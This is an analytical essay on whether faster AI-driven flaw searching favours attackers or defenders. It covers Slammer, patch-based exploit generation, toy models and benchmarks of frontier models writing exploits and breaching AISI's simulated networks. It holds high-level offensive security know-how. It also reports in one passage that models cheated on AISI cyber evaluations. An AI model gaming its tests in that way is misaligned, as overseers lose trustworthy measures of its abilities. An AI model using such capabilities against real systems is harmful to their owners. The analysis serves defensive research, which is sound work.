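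The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about sixteen doublings. Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate that would have taken it to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but it slowed down because it soon clogged the networks that carried it. Code Red, a worm of 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, so the same growth would have taken it about ten hours, in which an administrator might read a warning and disconnect a server. Slammer did most of its spreading in about ten minutes, early on a Saturday in Europe and late on Friday night in most of the United States, and almost nobody could react in time. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, judges the human response ineffective.

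Yet Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, in July 2002, as Bassill points out in *SQL Slammer*, and Slammer could not infect a machine that had it. Patching failed as a safeguard because owners could safely delay it only if they had time to react to an attack, and a worm that doubled every few seconds left them no time.

Recovery was easy by comparison. An expert interviewed by IT World Canada recommended restarting the server, installing the fix or closing the network port the worm came through. Slammer also carried no destructive code, so the harm came mainly from overloaded networks and disabled servers. A worm that erased data would have done its damage before anyone closed a port. The year before, Staniford and his co-authors had warned of worms that would infect every vulnerable machine within tens of seconds, too fast for any human response. Only automatic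 measures, or ones already in place, could stop such a worm.

### Attacks worked out from the fix

Installing fixes promptly would have stopped Slammer, but publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Before 2008, skilled people compared the old and new versions of a program by hand to find what had changed. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of that work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*.

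Suppose the old version of a program accepts file names of any length and the new version rejects names of more than 255 characters. The maker presumably found that long names do damage, so a 300-character name is a good candidate for an attack on anyone who still has the old version. Help Net Security's *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* describes a program, built by researchers, that looked for newly added checks of this kind and calculated inputs that would fail them. It reports that the researchers' program produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from their published patches, in many cases within minutes or less.

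The security consultancy Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that the program did not produce working exploits, since turning a patch into a complete attack takes many steps and the program automated only one. The blog post *Thoughts on Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2009) adds that the method covers only patches that introduce input checks. Both objections seem right, and they make the result a demonstration rather than a ready-to-use attack. But anyone who relied on attackers being slow to read patches had lost part of that protection, and AI systems have since automated more of the remaining steps.

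Microsoft was then sending out its patches in stages. Brumley and his co-authors pointed out that an attacker who received a patch early could use it against the many machines still waiting for theirs. The obvious fix is to deliver patches to everyone at nearly the same time, which shortens the period of danger but doesn't make the patch harder to read.

### When does a faster search win?

The history of DES suggests that mechanised search defeats a safeguard if the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the defender's effort (linear growth). It fails if each small addition by the defender multiplies the attacker's work (exponential growth).

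Lengthening a key makes the attacker's work grow exponentially, while slowing down a password hash makes it grow only linearly with the defender's own, because the defender has to run the same slow calculation at every login. The table compares what each defender must do to cancel a gain in the attacker's speed, assuming a password check initially takes a tenth of a second.

| Attacker's gain in speed | Bits to add to a random key | New duration of one password check |
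|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 10 | 100 seconds |
| A million times | 20 | 28 hours |
| A trillion times | 40 | 3,200 years |

A slow hash can keep pace with small improvements in hardware, but nobody will wait 28 hours to log in.

Adding parts to a safeguard multiplies the attacker's work only if he learns nothing until he has every part right. Each Enigma rotor multiplied the number of settings by 26, and the plugboard multiplied it by 150 trillion, but the Bombe succeeded because a codebreaker could test the rotors without knowing the plugs. Hobbs similarly set the Bramah padlock's sliders one at a time. DES did meet the condition against someone trying keys one after another, because a key with 55 of its 56 bits correct produces gibberish, just as any other wrong key does.

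The Slammer worm fits the rule badly. Its victims were not relying on a large set of possibilities that they could have made larger, and the fix stopped the worm at any speed. The worm succeeded because it spread faster than people could react. Its search for victims does fit the rule. At its peak, Slammer tried about 55 million addresses a second, so in 80 seconds it could make as many tries as the internet then had addresses. Random tries among the internet's newer 128-bit addresses would almost never hit a machine. But Staniford and his co-authors had already described worms that start from a prepared list of targets and so barely need to search.

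Patch-based attacks fit badly for another reason. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2014) explain in *Automatic Exploit Generation* that each new branch in a program, a point where it does one thing or another, can double the number of paths a tool has to check. Forty branches may give a trillion paths. The attacker's work can therefore grow exponentially here too, but this gives the defender little security, because the defender's own testers face the same growth and the attacker can see from the patch which branch to examine. The attacker also needs only one flaw and may find it without searching the whole program.

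Of these five famous cases, only DES fits the rule without reservations, so the support for the rule is thin. The arithmetic of exhaustive search doesn't depend on the cases, though. They mostly show how attackers avoid an exhaustive search. With Enigma and passwords, attackers exploited human predictability. Trying likely words instead of every string of eight letters saves a password thief as much work as a machine 800,000 times faster would. Correctly guessing one stock phrase removed the plugboard from the Enigma search, which saved Bletchley Park as much work as a machine 150 trillion times faster would have.

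## Does more searching favour the attacker or the defender?

The codebreakers at Bletchley Park searched for Enigma settings, and no search by the Germans could have stopped them. With software, however, both sides can search the same program for flaws, and a defender who finds one first can remove it. If AI reduces the effort of searching a thousandfold for everybody, either side could gain the advantage.

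### One flaw against all of them

An attacker usually needs only one way in, while the defender has to close every one. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives a numerical example. Suppose a large program such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, tests the program for 1,000 hours a year in his spare time. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

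In a year Paddy finds about one bug (1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). Brian does 10,000 times as much work and finds about 10,000 bugs, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10% for Brian, which doesn't follow from his own inputs and seems to be a slip.)

Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. Only 1% of the bugs might matter for security, but then Paddy would need just a hundred helpers, and their combined effort would still be a hundredth of Brian's. One change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. He thought the last option unlikely in commercial software because it would make applications harder to write. He concluded that attack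 is simply easier than defence.

But his example gives a different answer if both sides speed up enough. The table multiplies Paddy's and Brian's hours by the same factor, on the assumption that Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it.

| Speed-up for both | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of bugs Brian misses | Bugs Paddy can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37% | 37 |
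| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

The first hundredfold speed-up greatly helps Paddy, the attacker, but after a further tenfold speed-up Brian, the defender, has found nearly all the bugs and Paddy has few left to exploit. The calculation's assumptions favour Brian, because he starts with far more resources and every bug is equally hard to find.

### A toy model with 100 flaws

A simpler model separates the two sides' success from the hours they work. It is a toy, and its numbers describe no real system. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender has already fixed each one with probability *d*, independently. A flaw is usable if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability a(1 − d). The chance that at least one of the 100 is usable is therefore

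1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰⁰.

| Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender has fixed each flaw (d) | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9 | About 60% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.1 | About 9% |

An attacker who finds very few of the flaws in a program nobody has defended does about as well as one who finds 90% of the flaws in a program whose defender has fixed 99%. The defender is reasonably safe only in the last row, after fixing 999 of every 1,000 flaws. The number of flaws also matters. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, the attacker in the last row would almost certainly have a usable one, and with ten flaws his chance would be about 1%. This supports Anderson's advice to keep the critical part small.

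Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reached a similar pattern with a model of how many zero-days an attacker can expect to hold. If the system has N flaws, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in the number of flaws each would expect to find, the expected number of zero-days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker expects 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, 9 when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker. At high effort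 the defender misses few of the flaws the attacker finds. They compare this to a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because an invader can walk round a wall that covers only half.

Their formula gives the average number of zero-days, but an attacker who needs only one is much harder to stop than that average suggests. If both sides find 99% of the toy program's flaws, the attacker has fewer than one zero-day on average but still has a 63% chance of having at least one. The switch from favouring the attacker to favouring the defender may therefore come very late.

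Both models also assume that the attacker needs only one flaw. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the idea that a defender's job is to leave no vulnerabilities. Sandboxing, for example, confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over must find further flaws to reach anything valuable. If he has to get through three such layers, each an independent copy of the toy program, his chance of success falls from about 60% to about 21% in the third row of the table, and from 9% to less than one in a thousand in the fourth. It stays at almost 100% in the second row, so layers help most when the defender has already found nearly all the flaws in each.

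### Can the flaws run out?

The defensive phase arrives only if the supply of flaws is small enough to exhaust. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, offer some evidence on ordinary bugs, most of them unrelated to security. In 20 open-source projects, they counted 2,457 bugs that were present on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the pace of the fixes, they estimate that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the original bugs within five years, and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. This suggests that even popular projects are far from running out of bugs.

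The estimate also leaves out bugs that maintainers would never get round to fixing. Paina and colleagues had AI agents search the same projects. Of the findings that matched no maintainer's fix, an independent panel of AI judges accepted 84% as real bugs. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings would still be unfixed in ten years. Many may be too minor to be worth fixing, but an attacker would look through them for the ones that aren't.

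Programs also change, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model holds the number of flaws constant. They say that defenders win in the long run only if they find most of their flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. Suppose each January's release adds 50 flaws, and the defender fixes 90% of all the flaws present during the year. The number left in December settles at between five and six. With a 99% fixing rate it settles at about half a flaw, but each January still adds 50, and an attacker who searches quickly can use those before the defender reaches them. If AI tools double the amount of new code without making it any better, all these flaw counts double.

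The remedy in this example is to search before the release, when only the defender has the code. Faster searching at that stage helps only the defender, because a company that can't delay a release for a year of human testing might delay it for a night of machine testing. This doesn't help software that is already in use.

### The rising price of the next flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume in their simple model that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws, until none are left. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found diminishing returns instead. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs and worked out how adding machines would change the results. Doubling the machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws again. But each additional *new*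 flaw within the same time required multiplying the number of machines. If each new flaw requires a doubling, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines.

Searching finds the easy flaws first. A flaw that one random input in a thousand triggers appears almost at once, while a flaw that only one in a trillion triggers may never appear. Each doubling of effort finds only a few more of the rare flaws.

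The growing difficulty of finding new bugs helps a defender who has already searched hard. In Böhme and Falk's illustration, Google has stopped finding anything new on 25,000 machines, so it runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker using the same setup would then need 250 million machines to find, at best, another five in a month. The computing power the attacker needs grows exponentially, much as it does against a longer cipher key, but the defender also has to use exponentially more. The extra searching is therefore worthwhile only for a defender who can outspend the attacker on computing.

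This result concerns fuzzers. AI agents read code and reason about it, so the same curve may not apply to them, but the little evidence available shows a similar one. Paina and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at four levels of effort. As its cost rose from $8 to $131, roughly four doublings, the share of the maintainers' bugs it found rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, or about three percentage points per doubling. These figures come from one model and one set of bugs, and a larger model the researchers tested gained somewhat more per doubling.

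Even if the curve does hold for AI agents, a new kind of search can start again near the easy end, where flaws take little searching to find. Fuzzers had been running for years on much of the world's important open-source software when AI systems began finding flaws in it. A defender who has exhausted one method is protected against attackers who use that method, but perhaps hardly at all against those who use another.

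### Do both sides find the same flaws?

A defender's search protects against an attacker only to the extent that both find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find. If he is right, a defender's search removes few of the flaws an attacker would have used, and more searching by both sides would strongly favour the attacker.

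The best-known measurement suggests that other people find few of an attacker's secret flaws within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, studied a stockpile of zero-days. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered 0.87% of a stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. At 5.7%, someone who holds ten secret flaws can expect more than nine to stay secret for a year. Schneier, in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gives a much higher figure from a different dataset, in which independent finders discovered 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. The two studies count different things, but even an attacker who lost 20% of his flaws in a year would still have eight out of ten, so neither rate comes close to protecting the defender.

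Those figures describe people, who have different habits and hunches, while two copies of the same AI model have much more in common. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might make the two sides' discoveries more alike, which would favour the defender.

Something like this seems to have happened to the Linux kernel in 2026. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) wrote that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now received five to ten a day, most of them correct. He also wrote that different people were reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. When a poster suggested that defenders should treat any flaw an AI model finds as already public, another kernel developer, greg k-h (2026), replied that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May,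 the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* adds that new kernel documentation requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly. Anderson had joked in 2001 that Brian would send in so many bugs that Microsoft would stop reading his messages.

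Duplicates on a mailing list don't yield a rediscovery rate, because nobody knows how many flaws only one person found and kept secret. Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models four attempts at each of 95 flaws that their company's AI system had found, and told the models which files to read. With some background on the code, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. The best single model found 65. One attempt by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average, because they miss partly different flaws. The company, AISLE, sells this kind of analysis, and pointing the models to the right files made the task much easier than a real search.

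Even a single model doesn't reliably report the same flaws from one run to the next. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) compared models' findings with those of Snyk's own scanner. When Claude, Anthropic's model, matched one of the scanner's findings, it usually did so in all five identical runs. But the models also reported 161 findings that the scanner had not, and 80 of those appeared in only one run of five. Some may have been false alarms, and Snyk has a commercial interest in showing that customers still need its scanner. Different models also seem to find few of the same hard flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found only two of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, though the testers gave it the right file each time. Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

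Paina and colleagues found that, within the same type of bug, GPT-5.6 Luna's runs overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. A team that relies on human review may therefore leave open the bugs that an attacker's agent will find. Running similar agents before an attacker does should help, especially if the team uses several different models and makes repeated attempts.

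How much the defender's searching helps depends on how many of the attacker's finds it covers. Suppose each side finds half of the toy program's 100 flaws. If the searches are independent, the attacker can use 25 flaws on average. If the defender has fixed 90% of the flaws the attacker finds, the attacker can use only five on average, but still has a 99% chance of having at least one. That chance falls to 39% if the defender has fixed 99% of them.

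Duplicates are also weak evidence that flaws are running out if the teams finding them use the same model. If two independent teams each find 50 flaws and 25 are the same, each has probably found about half of the flaws, so there are about 100 in all. Teams using the same model are likely to find the same flaws, so they could easily share 25 with thousands still undiscovered.

### Targets that were not worth attacking

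The models so far describe a defender who searches. Many organisations don't, but most of the weak ones have survived. The Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained this sort of survival by arguing that many attacks that would work aren't profitable. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite Herley's 2012 work for the finding that attackers choose targets where success is likely to bring in money. They argue that a shortage of skilled labour has limited the number of attacks, and that there were always more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them.

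A hypothetical example shows what happens when the skilled labour needed for an attack becomes cheap. At first, an attack costs $2,000 per target, mostly for that labour, and there are three kinds of target.

| Target | Number | Chance of success | Attacker's gain from a success | Expected gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 1,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Medium firms | 10,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
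| Small firms | 1,000,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $100 |

At $2,000 an attempt, only the large firms are worth attacking, and about 20 of them become victims. The small firms would be safe even with no security, because a successful attack would bring in less than it costs. If the cost falls a hundredfold to $20, every firm is worth attacking, and the number of victims rises to about 100,500, nearly all of them small firms. That is about 5,000 times as many victims, while the attackers' total profit rises only about twelvefold, from $8 million to $100 million.

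Real attackers also have to launder the money and risk prison, and those burdens don't fall so easily. In the example, where an attempt costs $20 and a success brings in $1,000, the newly attractive small firms don't need perfect defences. They stop being worth attacking once the chance of success drops below 2%.

Such firms probably won't make the effort in time. Murphy and Stone report a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies tend to increase their security spending after an attack, and they rarely pay for the harm to customers whose data they lose. A theory that assumes attackers and defenders raise their investment together doesn't describe these companies well.

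Easier attacks also change which software is worth an attacker's time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that writing an exploit takes about the same effort however many people use the program. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular software, and a hospital's custom booking system was partly protected because no one else used it. AI agents may remove most of that protection by reducing the effort an attack takes.

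### The opposed forecasts

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) argues that the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI threatens to tip it completely, even if AI beats human hackers only on speed or scale. It also describes how defenders might recover. AI would first help human researchers find flaws, then become a routine part of company operations, then find and repair flaws before software is released. Eventually organisations might patch other companies' products without waiting for the maker. The paper calls all of this speculation. The last step also raises questions about who is liable when an organisation's own patch breaks something.

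Andrew Lohn's 2025 analysis, as Murphy and Stone summarise it, also describes effects that could favour either side. AI will probably produce more software, and more complex software, for defenders to protect, and it may speed up the discovery of flaws. But it may also help designers build systems with fewer flaws.

Others expect attackers to gain more than defenders from more searching. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* takes this position, citing earlier work by Potter and co-authors. Part of the argument is that failures harm defenders more than they harm attackers. An attacking agent that breaks into only one target in a thousand may still make money, while a defensive agent that wrongly changes one working program in a thousand may cause an outage. Defenders also need time to install a fix after finding a flaw.

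*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested part of this argument in contests where AI agents attacked each other's systems while protecting their own. When a defence counted as successful only if the service kept running, the success rates of attack and defence showed no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that attackers must always win, but only weak evidence that the sides were equal. The two sides in a contest also start at the same time with similar resources, which is not true of a criminal attacking a dentist's office.

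The optimistic long-run forecast depends mainly on Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. That condition seems plausible for a small, well-funded program whose developers search every release with several AI models before publishing it. For a firm with old software and nobody to maintain it, more searching is likely to favour attackers for much longer, because d in the toy model stays near zero however good the tools become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. Nobody can directly measure how close a program is to the defensive phase, because that would require knowing how many flaws remain undiscovered.

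## How well do AI systems find and exploit software flaws?

By December 2026, the best AI systems could find old flaws in heavily tested software, turn some of them into working exploits and take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. Most of the tests that showed this included no human defenders. In the real attacks known so far, people have mostly used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

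### The search loop

To look for flaws, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started a copy of Mythos Preview there and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, such as that a photo viewer trusts the width written at the start of a file. To test this, it runs the viewer on a file with a false width. If nothing goes wrong, it revises the hypothesis or tries another. In the end it either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with an input that triggers the flaw.

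To save effort, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws, and the team starts with the highest-rated files. A list of constants gets a 1, while code that handles data from the internet gets a 5. After the search, another copy of the model reads each report and discards flaws that are real but trivial.

The loop suits machines because software can check the result. The team used a tool called Address Sanitizer, which stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. If 99 of every 100 hypotheses were wrong and an expert needed an hour to check each one, the expert would spend an average of 100 hours per flaw found. An automatic check takes seconds, so a model can be wrong nearly all the time and still be useful. Anthropic sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all of them turned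 out to be real.

A crash detector catches only flaws that corrupt a program's memory. If an online shop lets any customer open another customer's orders, nothing crashes, and confirming the flaw requires knowing who is allowed to see what. Most of the flaws Anthropic described in April were memory flaws, partly because these are easy to verify. The published evidence is therefore strongest for the kind of flaw that machines can check most easily.

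Reading the code also helps a model find flaws that fuzzers miss. Fuzzers had tested the widely used video program FFmpeg for years, but Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it that appears only when a single frame is divided into tens of thousands of slices. Ordinary video uses a handful per frame, and random changes to a file would almost never produce enough to trigger the flaw. But someone reading the code could notice that the slice count can grow too large for the space the program stores it in. The testers think this flaw would be hard to exploit.

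To trigger the 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, a number in a network message had to be below one limit and above another, higher one. This was possible because computer arithmetic wraps round at very large values, much as an old car's odometer returns to zero, but a human reviewer could reasonably dismiss it as impossible. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash OpenBSD machines remotely, but not to take control of them.

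DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this kind of search before Mythos Preview existed, in the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted and wrote patches without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, which was most of them, and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. The teams combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, so the results can't be credited to the models alone.

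### From a crash to a break-in

Crashing a program is a nuisance, but to steal data an attacker usually has to make the program run his own instructions, which is much harder. Critics of AI bug-finding could fairly say that a long list of crashes proved little about whether AI could break into systems.

In one test, Anthropic compared its models by running each of them once on roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in data, in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets.

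About one in sixty of Mythos Preview's crashes led to full control. A single run against one particular entry point would almost certainly have failed, but an attacker willing to target any of a thousand projects would have had ten to choose from.

In the Firefox test, Anthropic used 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages. Firefox 148 fixed them all. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview had five trials at each kind of crash, 250 in total, and produced 181 working exploits, plus partial control in another 29 trials. The 181 exploits cover at most 50 kinds of crash, so they don't represent 181 separate ways into Firefox.

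The test also left out the browser's sandbox, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over a user's computer. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview combined four flaws in another case to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's, but they could not publish the details.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two newer tests developed by academics. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Both tests give the model the flaw, so they measure how well it writes exploits, not how well it finds flaws.

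| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, trials with a working exploit | 181 of 250 | 2 of several hundred |
| ExploitBench, flaws giving full control | 21 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym, successes within two hours | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 |

ExploitBench keeps V8's own sandbox on, which answers part of the objection to the Firefox test, but full control there means roughly control of one browser tab. ExploitGym's standard test turns several protections off. To succeed, the exploit must fetch a secret value that only a more privileged program could read, and a judge must confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview fetched the secret 226 times, but 69 of those cases did not count as using the intended flaw. A real attacker could use any flaw that worked. Even with those 69 cases included, the model failed most of the tasks in the two hours allowed.

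One of the ExploitBench successes also bears on whether AI attackers need insight or only persistence. Mythos Preview wrote an unusually reliable exploit for a flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, said that he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan the model used but dismissed it as too complex.

ExploitBench may already be too easy for newer models. Mathrubhumi (2026), citing the company NeuralTrust AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September, scored 100%. If this second-hand figure is right, a model reached the maximum score within four months of Anthropic's report on the benchmark.

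### What outsiders could check

Over 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found by April were still unpatched, so the company could not safely publish them. To show that it had them, it published a hash of each secret report mentioned in the article. Once the company releases a report, anyone can hash it and confirm that it matches. The hash proves that Anthropic had the file in April but, as the company acknowledges, not that the file contained anything. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

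The company also hired security contractors to review reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. If the same rates held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But the reviewers were working for Anthropic, and the team sent them its most severe findings first, so the rates may not hold for the rest.

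Outsiders have since confirmed much of the claimed ability. XBOW, which specialises in simulated attacks, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. XBOW found that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic ran the ExploitBench trials of its own models, but the test's creators checked the results and transcripts.

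The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own narrow hacking exercises. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached the same level. In a later comparison, it averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

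None of these tests can confirm Anthropic's count of thousands of serious flaws. To confirm it, the people who maintain the affected software have to examine the reports.

Independent tests also have problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate their scores. Models may also rely on memory. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, the model sometimes referred to published instructions, so Anthropic put more weight on undiscovered flaws, which no model could have memorised.

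### Simulated networks

Breaking into a company usually takes many steps on many computers. AISI tests this with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

An early version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in three of ten attempts. The version that Anthropic gave its partners completed it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to finish the industrial attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten attempts in the same round of tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

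These networks were easy targets in some respects. They were small, their designers had arranged the flaws to form a route to the goal, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI also notes that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. On a defended network, an intruder who set off an alert at every step would often be caught before the twentieth step.

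AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of its protections, including separate zones for office work, administration and research, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual computers. The goal was administrative control of the research zone, and the designers did not deliberately include a route to it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

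GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. The table's run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its times and costs come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

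The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the difference between the two models is far too large to be luck.

The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the models found attack paths that nobody had deliberately put in the range. This answers the criticism that earlier ranges tested only whether a model could follow a planned route.

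A wrongly configured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the network's outward-facing computers, though they still had no login details. AISI plans to correct this and to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

Unlike most real networks, the simulated one had no cloud services, ordinary users or accumulated old equipment. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. Some of these differences make real networks harder to attack than the simulation, while others, such as the presence of old equipment, make them easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may have been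 more secure than many real ones.

The criticism about active defenders still applies to Zero Energy, which had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not show that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

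AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for the models' abilities, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could all improve the result. But the findings may overstate the danger to a company that has people watching its network.

A typical run costs $168 in computing, so the expense would hardly affect which companies a criminal chose to attack. The criminal would still need to get into the network, avoid being noticed and obtain a model that doesn't block such requests.

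### Ratings and availability

AISI expresses the general trend as a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but they completed nearly all the longest tasks in the set, so the test could no longer measure them well.

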